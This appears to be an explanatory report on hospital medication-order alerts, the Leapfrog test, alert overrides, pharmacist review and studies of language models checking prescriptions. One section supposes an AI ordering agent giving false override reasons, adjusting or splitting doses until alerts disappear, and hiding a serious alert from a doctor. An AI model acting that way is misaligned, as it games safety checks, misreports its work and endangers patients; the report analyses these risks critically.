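For an 80-year-old woman who weighs 50 kg and has a creatinine of 1.0 mg/dL, the result is about 35, roughly a third of a healthy young adult's rate. Many laboratories would report her creatinine as normal, so a rule that used only the blood test would miss her reduced kidney function. The formula gives no result without a recorded weight.

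When data are missing, the software often shows no alert, and the prescriber can't tell whether the check found no problem or couldn't be completed. For example, knowledge bases include warnings about drugs that harm a fetus, but Co and colleagues report that most hospitals struggle to keep pregnancy status up to date in the coded problem list, so the warnings often fail to appear.

Missing or wrong data can also produce false alerts. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020), a review of 23 studies, lists reasons prescribers gave for overriding alerts, including an out-of-date drug list, an incorrect allergy entry and a dose alert that relied on a weight missing from the record.

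### The Leapfrog test

The Leapfrog Group, a nonprofit that large employers and other buyers of health care founded in 2000, runs the best-known US test of these alerts. Researchers at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston and the University of Utah designed it, and they took almost all of the unsafe orders from real cases in which patients suffered injury or died. Leapfrog Group's *CPOE Evaluation Tool (V5.2) User Instructions* (2025) set out the procedure:

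1. Staff enter 9 to 13 imaginary patients into the hospital's live system or an exact copy of it. Each patient has an age, sex, weight, height, allergies, diagnoses and laboratory results.
2. A prescriber who regularly orders drugs for inpatients enters and signs the test orders, some of which are pairs of drugs.
3. The prescriber writes down any relevant warning, flag or block, and cancels each order before entering the next.
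4. Staff copy the responses into an online form, which calculates the score immediately.

The hospital has three hours to enter the patients and another three for the remaining steps. Pharmacists, nurses and IT staff may not enter the orders. If junior and senior doctors see different alerts, the hospital has to test the version with the fewest checks. Alerts that go only to a pharmacist don't count, and neither does information the prescriber has to click to see.

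The current test has eight categories. The scores in the table below are from *Inpatient EHR User Experience and Hospital EHR Safety Performance* (Classen, Longhurst and colleagues, 2023), which covers results from 112 hospitals for 2017 and 2018. The test had ten categories then, so two rows contain two scores.

| Category | Example | Unsafe orders flagged, 2017–2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate combinations | Clonazepam with lorazepam, two similar sedatives | 78% (interactions), 70% (duplicates) |
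| Excessive dose | Ten times the right dose of digoxin, a heart drug | 88% (single), 88% (daily) |
| Route | Hydroxyzine, an antihistamine, into a vein | 94% |
| Laboratory results | Nitrofurantoin, an antibiotic, in severe kidney failure | 52% |
| Monitoring | Warfarin with no prompt to order blood tests | 33% |
| Diagnosis | Certain beta-blockers for a patient with asthma | 32% |
| Age | Diazepam for a patient over 65 | 31% |
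| Excessive alerts | Hydrochlorothiazide with captopril, a common pairing for high blood pressure | No score given |

Unlike in the other categories, the correct response to orders in the last category is no warning. The test also includes control orders that shouldn't trigger a warning. A hospital that reports warnings for too many of these control orders gets no valid score and has to wait 120 days to try again. Otherwise, a hospital could score well by claiming that its system warned about everything.

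The overall score is the number of orders with a correct response divided by the number the hospital was able to enter. If a test has 40 orders, the hospital doesn't stock the drugs for 4 of them, and the system responds correctly to 27 of the rest, the score is 27 out of 36, or 75%. Blocking an order counts as much as warning about it. In the practice test, for instance, a hospital gets credit on the order for 1,000 mg a day of the epilepsy drug phenytoin if an alert appears or if the form won't accept the dose.

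To make cheating harder, each hospital gets a different selection from a larger pool of orders, and the feedback identifies only the potentially fatal orders the hospital missed and the unnecessary alerts. Hospitals still report their own results. The test measures only whether a warning appears, so a hospital gets full credit for an alert that its doctors always dismiss.

### How scores have changed

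The earliest results were poor. *Mixed Results In The Safety Performance Of Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Metzger, Welebob and colleagues, 2010) covered 62 hospitals that volunteered for the test. Their systems detected only 53% of the orders that would have killed the patient, and between 10% and 82% of those that would have caused other serious harm. Leapfrog Group (2010) published results from 214 hospitals tested between June 2008 and January 2010. On average, these hospitals' systems missed half of the routine unsafe orders and a third of the potentially fatal ones. Nearly all the hospitals improved after adjusting their systems and retaking the test.

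*National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems* (Classen, Holmgren and colleagues, 2020) provides the longest series of scores. The average rose from 53.9% in 2009, when 157 hospitals took the test, to 65.6% in 2018, when 1,812 did. Most of the hospitals tested in 2018 had not taken the test in 2009, so the rise doesn't measure how much any one hospital improved.

Basic checks, such as allergies and single doses, rose from 69.8% to 85.6% over the same period. Advanced checks, most of which depend on diagnoses, laboratory results or age, rose from 29.6% to 46.1%. Allergy alerts reached 98.4%, and Leapfrog has since dropped them from the test because hospitals scored so well on them. Alerts about drugs that are unsafe with a patient's diagnosis reached only 33.2%.

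Missing data can't explain most of these failures, since the hospitals had just entered complete records for the imaginary patients. Co and colleagues provide a better explanation, which is how hospitals configure their alerts. They ran one version of the test on Medi-Span with every alert turned on, before any hospital had configured it, and it scored 94%. The 358 hospitals they studied that used the same product averaged 61.1% in 2017, 65.7% in 2018 and 68.8% in 2019, and individual scores in 2018 ranged from 24.2% to 100%. For alerts about age, the product scored 100% and the hospitals averaged 22% in 2018, although every EHR contains the patient's age. For potentially fatal orders of all kinds, the product scored 100% and the hospitals averaged 81.2%.

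Two of the study's five authors work for Wolters Kluwer, which has an interest in showing that its product works and that hospitals weaken it. The comparison also left out the laboratory and monitoring categories, which the company couldn't test in this way. Few clinicians could work with a system that displayed every possible alert. Still, the gap is large, and most of it probably comes from how hospitals set up the product. The brand of EHR explained only about 0.1% of the variation between hospitals.

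The hospitals did much better than the product on one check, unsafe routes, scoring 95.3% to its 50%. Co and colleagues say that the product's rules didn't cover some unlikely routes. Many hospitals remove dangerous routes from the menu. Injecting the cancer drug vincristine into the spinal fluid is usually fatal, so some hospitals let prescribers order it only for injection into a vein.

More recent evidence is less complete. Co and colleagues put recent overall scores at about 75% but don't specify a year. They also cite preliminary results from the 2024 test for two groups of hospitals. Within each group, all hospitals used the same EHR and knowledge base. Scores ranged from 69% to 93% among the 17 hospitals in one group and from 26% to 89% among the 16 in the other. A developer who tests an AI ordering agent at one hospital can't assume that another hospital with the same software will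 have the same alerts.

The share of hospitals that meet Leapfrog Group's order-entry standard rose from 66% in 2018 to 90% in 2025, according to its *New Leapfrog Hospital Safety Grades Show Significant Improvement in Patient Safety Nationwide* (2026). The current standard requires prescribers to enter at least 85% of inpatient medication orders electronically and the system to flag at least 60% of common serious errors (Leapfrog Group, *Factsheet*, 2026). A hospital can therefore meet the standard even if its system misses 40% of these errors.

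Papers by Classen and by Co both cite a 2013 study in which hospitals had 43% fewer preventable adverse drug events for every five points they scored higher. That relationship can't hold across the whole scale, since a gain of 20 points would then eliminate about nine in ten preventable events. Hospitals with good alerts probably do other things well too, which may explain part of the difference.

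### How often prescribers override alerts

In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, prescribers overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts. Pharmacists, physicians and nurses then checked many of these overrides against the patients' charts and published guidelines. The share they considered appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100% and varied greatly by type of alert.

| Type of alert | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
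|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46–95% | 63–100% |
| Drug interaction | 56–96% | 0–95% |
| Dose | 82–97% | 44–89% |
| Kidney function | 74–97% | 12–88% |
| Duplicate drug or therapy | 29–96% | 82–98% |

Reviewers within the same study mostly agreed. The wide ranges probably reflect differences in the alerts, the patients and the standards that each team applied. In one intensive-care study, reviewers judged none of the overrides of drug-interaction alerts appropriate, while reviewers in two other intensive-care studies judged more than 80% appropriate.

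The override rate alone is a poor measure of safety, because prescribers can have good reason to override an alert. At the hospital with the highest rate, 96.2%, reviewers agreed with 84.5% of the overrides. In a study of US outpatients, prescribers overrode about 60% of interaction alerts, but reviewers agreed with 12% of those overrides. For every 100 alerts, there were therefore about 15 inappropriate overrides at the hospital and 53 among the outpatients. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the hospital's covers several types of alert.

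Five of the 23 studies examined patient outcomes, and all five linked inappropriate overrides to more adverse drug events.

When prescribers override an alert, the reason they give often promises some later action. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) reports that physicians at a hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia, overrode 92.2% of 7,098 interaction alerts from 2020. The most common reason was "will monitor as recommended" (33%), followed by a promise to adjust the dose (27.1%). These can be good reasons, but only if someone then does the monitoring or changes the dose.

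### Alert fatigue

The usual explanation for inappropriate overrides is alert fatigue. *Physicians' Perceptions on the usefulness of contextual information* quotes the researcher Heleen van der Sijs, who defined it as a mental state in which alerts take so much time and energy that prescribers override both relevant and irrelevant ones. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, published in 2026, describes overriding as a habit that false alerts create over time. A prescriber who has correctly dismissed the last 20 warnings may click through the next without reading it.

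High override rates are consistent with alert fatigue but don't prove it, because prescribers would also dismiss a useless alert if it were the only one they saw that day. Jessica Ancker and colleagues (2017) tested the effect of volume more directly in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, a study of 112 primary care clinicians. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one they received during a patient's visit. Those reminders were about recommended care, not drug dangers, but repeated drug alerts probably have a similar effect.

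Fixing alerts that don't work as intended is probably the safest way for hospitals to reduce the number of alerts. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) describes a suicide-risk alert for nurses that relied on diagnoses in the patient's long-term problem list, when it should have used the reason for admission. Another alert, which reminded hospital doctors to check a patient's home medications, also appeared when an outpatient clinician opened the record.

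Better use of data can remove other false alerts. Interaction checks have to include drugs that a patient has recently stopped, because some stay in the body for weeks. Others are gone within hours, so using the same time cut-off for all drugs produces unnecessary warnings. *The Impact of Customized Screening Intervals on the Burden of Drug-Drug Interaction* (2024) describes how University Hospitals Leuven, in Belgium, tried cut-offs adapted to the drugs involved. Allergy alerts can also be unnecessary when a patient has taken the drug without a reaction since the allergy was recorded, but nobody has corrected the allergy list.

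Hospitals can also raise the threshold for an alert or turn off a whole category. This is easy, but it removes correct warnings along with false ones. The low scores for age and diagnosis alerts suggest that many hospitals have done this. Poly and colleagues suggest starting with duplicate, allergy and formulary alerts, because reviewers agreed with most overrides of those.

The effect of fewer alerts on patient safety is much less clear. The Leuven study measured alerts per 100 prescriptions, and a fall in that number could mean fewer irrelevant alerts or fewer useful ones. It is also uncertain how much the alerts protected patients in the first place. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, which reviewed research up to the end of 2024, started from the position that the effect of interaction alerts on patients' health was unproven.

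### A hard stop for warfarin

If prescribers ignore warnings, a hospital can block the order. Brian Strom and colleagues (2010) tested this in a randomised trial, *Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert to Prevent a Drug Interaction*. They assigned 1,981 clinicians at two academic medical centres in Philadelphia either to a near-total block on ordering warfarin and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole together or to a control group without the block.

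The block counted as a success if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. This happened after 111 of 194 alerts (57.2%) in the group with the block, compared with 20 of 148 similar cases (13.5%) in the control group, a change in prescribing that few alerts match.

The researchers nevertheless stopped the trial early because the block had delayed treatment for four patients who needed it immediately. Two had to wait for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. The trial counted changed orders but didn't measure bleeding, so it can't show whether the block prevented more harm than it caused.

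The warfarin interaction is dangerous, but a doctor can sometimes have good reason to accept it. For example, this antibiotic is the standard treatment for one serious type of pneumonia, and the doctor can lower the warfarin dose and order more frequent blood tests. A hard stop is better suited to orders that are never right, such as vincristine injected into the spinal fluid. If a hard stop has legitimate exceptions, the prescriber needs a quick way to reach someone who can lift it.

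### When an AI agent receives the alert

Alert fatigue in the ordinary sense shouldn't be a problem for an AI agent, which can read the hundredth alert of the day as carefully as the first. It can also search the record in seconds to see whether the patient has taken the drug combination before or had a recent kidney test. But whether the agent receives the alert at all depends on how it connects to the EHR.

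But an agent could also fail by giving a false reason for overriding an alert. Prescribers commonly give short stock phrases as reasons, and a language model can easily produce a plausible one. If a doctor writes "will monitor as recommended", that doctor or a colleague will probably see the patient again the next day. An agent whose task ends when it submits the order may never return to it, so the same reason is false unless the agent also orders the necessary blood test or tells someone that the patient needs one.

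An agent could also change the order just enough to make the alert disappear. Suppose a hospital has set its dose alerts to appear when an order exceeds the recommended maximum by more than 25%. For ibuprofen, with a maximum of 3,200 mg a day, the alert would appear above 4,000 mg. An agent that started at 4,800 mg and reduced the dose until the alert stopped could settle on 4,000 mg, still 800 mg over the maximum. It might also split a large dose between two orders, or move the real instructions into a free-text note. People use these workarounds too, but an agent can try many versions of an order quickly, and it may learn to get around alerts if its developers reward it for completing orders.

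An agent that obeyed every alert would not be safe either. Reviewers agreed with more than 80% of the overrides of duplicate alerts, so the agent would often withhold or change a drug that the patient needed. Hard stops in particular can delay treatment, as in the warfarin trial. A blocked doctor can phone the pharmacy, but an agent might only report that it couldn't complete the task, leaving the patient to wait until somebody noticed.

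No published test from 2025 or 2026 seems to have given AI agents realistic order-entry alerts and measured how they respond, although a recent preprint could exist. The closest evidence is *SycoEval-EM* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), in which simulated emergency patients pressed 20 language models for unnecessary care. Across 1,875 conversations, some models never gave in and others always did. The choice of model could therefore matter a great deal for alerts as well, but a patient's pleading and a software warning are different kinds of pressure. A model that gives in easily to patients might also give in easily to alerts, which would make it not cautious enough with patients and too cautious with alerts.

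*ClinAuth*, a benchmark on medical models that defer to authority, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, describes a failure in which a model stays silent about a harmful decision to avoid conflict or a penalty. An agent acting on a senior doctor's instructions could fail this way if it overrode a serious alert because the doctor had asked for the drug, and never told the doctor about the alert.

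## What does pharmacist review add?

In four hospital studies of pharmacist review, staff intervened on or found fault with 2% to 9% of orders. Pharmacists also miss errors. In two recent tests, pharmacists working alone found only about half of the problems experts had identified. They found more with help from a language model, but both tests used human prescribers' errors rather than orders written by AI.

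### What the pharmacist checks

A signed order joins a queue on the pharmacist's screen. According to *Closed-Loop Medication Management with an Electronic Health Record System*, which covers US and Finnish hospitals, the pharmacist then considers the patient's kidney function, age, sex, weight, allergies and other drugs, and the order's dose, route, frequency and duration. Pharmacists also see alerts, which cover many of the same points.

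Pharmacists can catch errors that alerts miss because they can use information that nobody has entered as coded data. Suppose a doctor orders a full dose of the anticoagulant enoxaparin for this evening. The dose suits the patient's weight and kidney function, so no alert appears. A pharmacist who reads the surgeon's note will see that the patient has an operation tomorrow morning and could bleed.

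But the pharmacist has to open the note. Ojha, Anderson and colleagues report in *Design and evaluation of an electronic prospective medication order review system* that professional and accreditation bodies specify only some of what a review should cover, and that hospitals apply the list differently. They timed pharmacists at the Mayo Clinic, a large US hospital group, as they reviewed orders for ten common drugs. The median review took 10 seconds, and a quarter took 34 seconds or more. Another quarter took 4 seconds or less, which may be enough for a routine laxative but isn't enough to read a chart.

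*Medication Dispensing*, guidance from the main US hospital accreditor, the Joint Commission, requires a pharmacist to review all orders, with limited exceptions. These include emergencies in which waiting could harm the patient and cases where a single practitioner orders, prepares and gives the drug, as can happen in an emergency department. Hospitals can't automatically verify selected drugs as a blanket practice, even drugs they consider safe.

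### How often pharmacists intervene

Intervention rates depend on the drugs, the patients and what each hospital counts. At a hospital in Jeddah, Saudi Arabia, pharmacists intervened on 9.1% of about 155,600 electronic orders in early 2020 (Alwadie, Naeem and colleagues, 2021, *A Methodological Assessment of Pharmacist Therapeutic Intervention Documentation (TID)*). At a children's hospital, pharmacists made 982 interventions in 16,700 order reviews, a rate of 5.9% (*The Difference in Pharmacists’ Interventions across the Diverse Settings*). For Mayo's ten common drugs, the rate was 2.0%.

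A pharmacist's intervention doesn't always change the order. *Application of information-intelligence technologies in pharmacy intravenous admixture services* describes a Chinese hospital where reviewers judged 2.33% of 709,040 orders inappropriate over three months of 2019. They got 86% of these corrected, and the rest went ahead anyway. A year later, after the hospital had introduced rule-based review software and a reference handbook for clinicians, reviewers judged 1.66% of orders inappropriate and got 99% of those corrected.

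Some pharmacist interventions have little to do with safety. *Evaluating Clinical Pharmacist Interventions in a Tertiary Care Hospital*, another Saudi study, covers 38,143 interventions. Of these, 77.2% concerned a wrong dose, but 6.6% concerned drug availability and 3.2% were requests for information.

The share of serious errors that pharmacists intercept is much harder to measure. Cabri, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *Pharmacist intervention on prescribing errors*, recorded the errors that pharmacists caught at 11 US hospitals over six weeks and graded the harm each might have caused. Such a study can't give the share intercepted, because it leaves out the errors that pharmacists missed. According to *Medication Dispensing Errors and Prevention*, in the medical reference work StatPearls, nurses and pharmacists identify 30% to 70% of ordering errors, a wide range that doesn't separate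 the pharmacists' contribution from the nurses'.

Pharmacists probably miss more errors when their workload is higher. Pharmacy Times' *What Makes Pharmacist Mistakes More Likely?* (2015) reports on a study of 50 pharmacists and nearly 1.9 million orders at a medical centre in Houston. The more orders pharmacists had to verify, the more likely they were to make mistakes. The researchers knew of only 92 errors, about one in 20,000 orders, but the true number was almost certainly higher, since a hospital learns of a missed error only if somebody notices and reports it. In the Nebraska survey *Health Information Technology Use and Patient Safety*, a third of pharmacists said they had been involved in at least one error in the previous six months, and they blamed most problems on workload.

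### The Mayo Clinic experiment

If many reviews take only seconds, software might be able to do some of them. Ojha and colleagues tested this with a system called EPMOR (electronic prospective medication order review). Six clinical pharmacists chose ten of the 20 drugs that Mayo's pharmacists verified most often, including acetaminophen, laxatives, the anti-nausea drug ondansetron and potassium chloride. They preferred drugs with straightforward criteria but included some riskier ones to test the system's limits.

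For each drug, the team wrote rules covering dose, route, frequency, allergies, laboratory results, duplicates, interactions and other reasons to avoid it. An order had to satisfy every rule to pass. The rules ran as silent alerts for five days in April 2022, while pharmacists reviewed the same orders in their usual way without seeing the alerts.

| | Passed the rules | Failed the rules | Total |
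|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist approved the order as written | 7,388 | 5,745 | 13,133 |
| Order changed or stopped at review | 105 | 166 | 271 |
| Total | 7,493 | 5,911 | 13,404 |

Ojha and colleagues report that the rules passed 56% of the orders that pharmacists approved. Pharmacists had approved 98.6% of the orders that passed, only slightly more than the 98.0% they approved overall. They changed or stopped 1.4% of the orders that passed and 2.8% of those that failed, so the rules were only a weak guide to which orders a pharmacist would change or stop.

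The result looks better in light of the reasons for the 105 disagreements. In 51 cases, someone changed the schedule, such as by moving a stomach drug to before meals. In 19, the rules and the pharmacist both flagged a duplicate but kept different copies of the order. Prescribers cancelled another 14 orders themselves, and nine changes only affected which cabinet supplied the drug. Five involved a heart-tracing measurement that some drugs can lengthen dangerously, and in most of these the pharmacist seemed to have used a result that was more than a week old or not yet final. The team reviewed the charts and found no significant safety concern.

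The rules were stricter for riskier drugs such as potassium, which can stop the heart if a patient gets too much. They rejected 30 of the 31 potassium orders that were changed or stopped at review, but they also rejected 71% of the potassium orders that pharmacists approved, so automatic verification would have saved little work on potassium orders.

The experiment shows that an ordinary EHR can run such rules on live orders and that, for these ten drugs, the rules rarely passed an order that a pharmacist had changed for a clinical reason. It doesn't show that the 7,388 orders were safe, because Ojha and colleagues treated the pharmacists' decisions as correct, including some made in four seconds or less. A bad order that both the pharmacist and the rules approved would count as a success.

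The results may not carry over to AI-written orders either. The team's listed criteria don't include the reason for treatment, so a correct dose of a drug the patient doesn't need could pass. Clinicians make that mistake too, but an AI system might make it more or less often. The experiment also included only adults and drugs hospitals routinely order.

*A Hybrid Rule-Based and Machine Learning–Based Clinical Decision Support System* describes a related approach for anticoagulants, in which a statistical model learns from past cases to predict which orders will need a pharmacist's intervention. Training on pharmacists' decisions has a similar drawback, because the errors they missed are labeled as good orders in the training data.

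### Language models that check orders

Unlike rule-based checks, language models can read clinical notes. Ong, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety*, tested this in Singapore with 40 fictional cases from 16 specialties. Each case included a clinical note and a prescription, and the median number of drug orders was 13. The cases contained 91 errors adapted from hospital records, and an expert panel judged 29 of them capable of causing serious harm.

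Six pharmacists reviewed some cases alone and others with the output of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model that has since been replaced. To get credit for catching an error, a reviewer had to identify the drug and the problem and propose a suitable response that posed no significant risk to the patient.

| Reviewer | All errors | Serious errors |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 51% | 52% |
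| Pharmacist alone | 46% | About 44% |
| Both together | 61% | 66% |

The 44% is calculated from the study's statement that pharmacists did 1.5 times as well on serious errors with the model. The overall differences between the three arrangements were not statistically significant, and the study had only six pharmacists, so chance could explain much of the gain. Pharmacists using the model still missed a third of the serious errors. On dosing errors, they did worse with the model (43%) than without it (52%).

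A newer study, *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026), found a much larger benefit. It used 213 real outpatient prescriptions from a Shanghai hospital, and senior pharmacists judged 62 of them inappropriate. Two junior pharmacists each reviewed half of the prescriptions alone and the other half with a small open model, Qwen3-14B. They caught 55% of the inappropriate prescriptions alone and 98% with the model. With the model, they also took about half as long and raised no more false alarms.

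The Shanghai task was easier. The prescriptions had a median of two drugs, and 51 of the 67 errors were drugs that didn't match the recorded diagnosis. The software gave the model each drug's official package insert, which lists the approved uses. None of the errors was a significant drug interaction, and the model had no access to allergy records or kidney test results.

The newest comparison suggests that the package inserts mattered. *Performance of large language models in prescription review* (Huang, Sun and Liu, 2026) tested five models on 100 prescriptions from a Chinese pharmacy competition. The prescriptions contained 270 known problems, of which Kimi K2 found 70%, DeepSeek 65%, Qwen3.5-Plus 57%, Doubao 52% and GPT-4o-mini 45%. GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, so its last place is weak evidence about OpenAI's current models.

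On average, the five models found 78% of the errors in dosage form or route but only 41% of the mismatches between drug and diagnosis. Qwen3.5-Plus found 17% of the mismatches, although the smaller Qwen model in Shanghai had flagged every inappropriate prescription. The two tests used different prescriptions and scoring, but supplying the right reference text may matter more than model size. The models also did worse on cancer and children's prescriptions than on respiratory ones. Huang and colleagues left false alarms out of the main score, so a model could have scored well by listing every conceivable problem.

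False alarms matter more when errors are rare. In Shanghai, 29% of the prescriptions were inappropriate, and the model wrongly flagged about 10% of the good ones. If only 2% of orders needed a change, as at Mayo, the same model would flag about 20 problem orders and 97 good ones per thousand. Pharmacists would see about five false alarms for each real problem, and could develop the same fatigue that prescribers have with ordinary alerts.

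### Detecting a problem and fixing it

The most detailed evidence on how a language model fails at medication review comes from general practice in England. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025) drew on the records of 2.1 million adults in Cheshire and Merseyside. The study deliberately included many complicated cases, and 277 patients remained after unusable records were removed. gpt-oss-120b, a model OpenAI released in 2025 for anyone to download and run, reviewed each patient's whole record instead of a single new order, and an experienced clinician marked its findings.

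The model flagged all 206 patients in whom the clinician found problems that needed action, and correctly left 59 of the other 71 unflagged (83.1%). But it identified all the problems correctly in only 121 of the 206, and proposed a fully correct response for only 71 of those 121. Including the 59 patients it correctly left unflagged, its output was fully correct for 130 of the 277 patients (46.9%).

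Normand and colleagues sorted 178 failures by cause:

| Cause | Failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence when information was missing | 51 | Withholding methotrexate, an immune-suppressing drug, without asking the specialist |
| Applying a guideline without regard to the patient | 49 | Restarting every heart drug that a frail 80-year-old had stopped |
| Misunderstanding how UK care works | 30 | Treating 2.5 mg and 1.25 mg ramipril tablets as a duplicate, when the intended dose was 3.75 mg |
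| Wrong facts | 25 | Stating that a brand of angina tablet contained an opioid |
| Right goal, unsafe steps | 23 | Stopping amitriptyline at once instead of gradually |

Only 14% of the failures were factual. A drug database could correct those, but it wouldn't show that a patient is near the end of life and has different priorities. The model also had no free-text notes and was instructed to be decisive, so some of the overconfidence may have come from the set-up.

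The clinician judged that 48.3% of the failures would have caused no harm and 43.5% mild harm if someone had followed the advice without checking it. One failure, advice to stop the heart drug verapamil immediately, could have caused severe harm.

The perfect detection rate is probably too high. A single clinician did all the marking and saw the model's answers while marking, which makes it easier to agree with them. Normand and colleagues checked for this by running the model ten times on each patient. Patients it had not flagged the first time stayed unflagged in only 63% of the repeat runs. The clinician agreed with the original flags more often than the model's repeat runs did, which suggests that seeing the answers influenced the marking.

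### Would pharmacists approve AI orders too readily?

An AI system can write every order in the same fluent and complete form, so a wrong order may look just like a correct one. A pharmacist who has approved hundreds of correct orders might stop checking them properly. This is an example of automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review, considers it plausible that fluent text makes the bias worse but found no study that had tested this directly.

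The review describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues told 27 radiologists that an AI system had suggested a rating for each mammogram. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but some later ones were deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

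Pharmacists resisted wrong advice much better in *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, Rowell and colleagues, 2025), a trial in which 30 US pharmacists compared photographs of pills in a bottle with a reference image. Without AI, they rejected 81.2% of the wrongly filled bottles. Of the bottles the AI wrongly approved, they rejected 76.7%, or 83.3% if the screen also showed the AI's uncertainty estimate. But each pharmacist saw only two such bottles, so the last two percentages come from 30 decisions each and differ by only two decisions.

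AI advice affected pharmacists more clearly when it rejected a correct bottle. They accepted the bottle 81.2% of the time, or 86.2% with the uncertainty display, compared with 94.6% without AI. Eye-tracking data in *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists* (Tsai, Kim and colleagues, 2025) show that pharmacists looked at the photographs for longer when the advice was wrong, so they hadn't stopped checking.

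This is only indirect evidence about medication orders, because comparing two pictures takes no clinical judgement. The researchers also chose the images so that the AI system was wrong about a fifth of the time, which gave pharmacists good reason to stay alert. Pharmacists might check less carefully if the system were wrong once in a thousand orders.

The Singapore and Shanghai studies come closer, because their pharmacists reviewed prescriptions. In Singapore, dosing accuracy dropped, and wrong advice may have misled some of the pharmacists. In Shanghai, the pharmacists accepted 5 of the model's 15 false alarms. But the Shanghai study couldn't show whether pharmacists check less carefully when the model raises no alarm, because the model flagged every inappropriate prescription. Liu and colleagues consider this a real risk and recommend regular audits of unflagged prescriptions.

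None of these studies directly tested whether pharmacists catch serious errors in AI-written orders. A direct test would give pharmacists a realistic stream of such orders, with a few serious errors among them, and count how many of those errors they approved.

One possible safeguard is to show the AI system's opinion only after the pharmacist has decided. Kim, Rowell and colleagues tried this with 50 pharmacists and the same pill-checking task (*Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists’ Trust*, 2026). Pharmacists lost the most trust in the system when it wrongly challenged a correct decision to accept a bottle. The analysis covered trust, not accuracy, so it doesn't show whether this timing catches more errors.

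Supporters of automation reply that pharmacists spend much of their time on routine orders and could use it for harder cases. Pharmacy Times' *Building the Autonomous Pharmacy* (2026) describes this shift as a long-standing goal of US health systems. There is better evidence that automation saves time than there is about how pharmacists would use that time. In Shanghai, the average review time fell from 2.33 minutes to 1.12, not counting the time the model took to run beforehand.

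At Mayo, Ojha and colleagues estimated that automatic verification of the ten drugs would free 28.7 hours a week, less than one full-time job across hospitals in several states. The estimate probably understates the time saved, because it uses the median of 10 seconds per order and some reviews took much longer. But it doesn't subtract the time needed to keep the rules up to date.

Neither study tracked what pharmacists did with the time they saved. They might spend it on patients with failing kidneys or 20 medications, for whom careful reading is most likely to catch something an alert missed. A hospital could instead give each pharmacist more orders to verify, which the Houston study suggests would lead to more mistakes.

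## How much harm do all the checks together prevent?

Hospitals that replaced paper orders with order entry have usually recorded about half as many medication errors afterwards. Pooled studies also show about half as many injuries, but those studies are few and weakly designed. Because hospitals that use paper orders also have pharmacists and nurses checking them, the studies measure how much electronic checks add to human ones, not the difference between having checks and having none.

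### What happened when hospitals gave up paper

The study that did most to interest US hospitals in order entry came from Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. *Effect of computerized physician order entry and a team intervention* (Bates, Leape and Cullen, 1998) compared six units before and after the hospital introduced a system that checked doses, allergies, interactions and laboratory results. It counted serious errors that nobody caught before they reached the patient. Rates are per 1,000 patient-days, where a patient-day is one patient in hospital for one day.

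| Serious errors that reached the patient | Paper | Order entry | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injured the patient | 4.69 | 3.88 | −17% |
| Could have injured the patient but didn't | 5.99 | 0.98 | −84% |
| All | 10.7 | 4.86 | −55% |

About 86% of the improvement was a reduction in errors that happened not to hurt anyone. The drop in injuries was small enough to be due to chance. Bates and colleagues also gave half of the units a team programme that changed the pharmacists' role, and it added nothing to the effect of order entry. That result applies to the pharmacists' extra work, not to their ordinary review of orders.

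In a 1999 follow-up, Bates and colleagues tracked three medical units at the same hospital through four periods, one with paper orders and three with increasingly sophisticated software. Errors other than missed doses fell 81%, from 142 to 26.6 per 1,000 patient-days, and serious errors that nobody caught fell 86%. The hospital had written its own software and kept improving it, so a hospital that installs a commercial product may not do as well.

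*The effectiveness of computerized order entry at reducing preventable adverse drug events* (Nuckols, Smith-Spangler and colleagues, 2014) pooled 16 studies of adult hospital care. The rate of medication errors with order entry was 0.46 times the rate with paper orders (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.60). Six of the studies also counted preventable adverse drug events. All six found a decline with order entry, and the pooled ratio was 0.47 (0.31 to 0.71).

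Thirteen of the 16 studies compared a period before order entry with a period after it, so anything else that changed at the hospital could have contributed. The results ranged from 84% fewer errors to twice as many. Nuckols and colleagues looked for reasons and found only one clear pattern, that hospitals with more errors under paper ordering improved more. Part of this may be an artefact, because a hospital that has an unusually bad period before the switch will tend to look better afterwards even if the new system has no effect.

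The pooled data show no clear advantage for order-entry systems with decision support. Those systems reduced errors by 56% and systems without it by 49%, a difference that chance could explain. PSNet suggests that decision support may be the part that matters most, and that order entry without it may prevent mainly trivial errors. The pooled data don't confirm that, but they include only four systems without decision support, too few to rule it out.

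The best-designed study comes from the Australian children's hospital where Raban and colleagues later analysed technology-related errors. In *Short- and long-term effects of an electronic medication management system* (Westbrook, Li and colleagues, 2022), eight groups of wards switched from paper in random order, with those still on paper as the comparison. Pharmacists reviewed 35,260 orders for errors. In the first 70 days after the switch, the overall rate of clinical errors did not change significantly, but the rate of potentially harmful ones rose by 62%.

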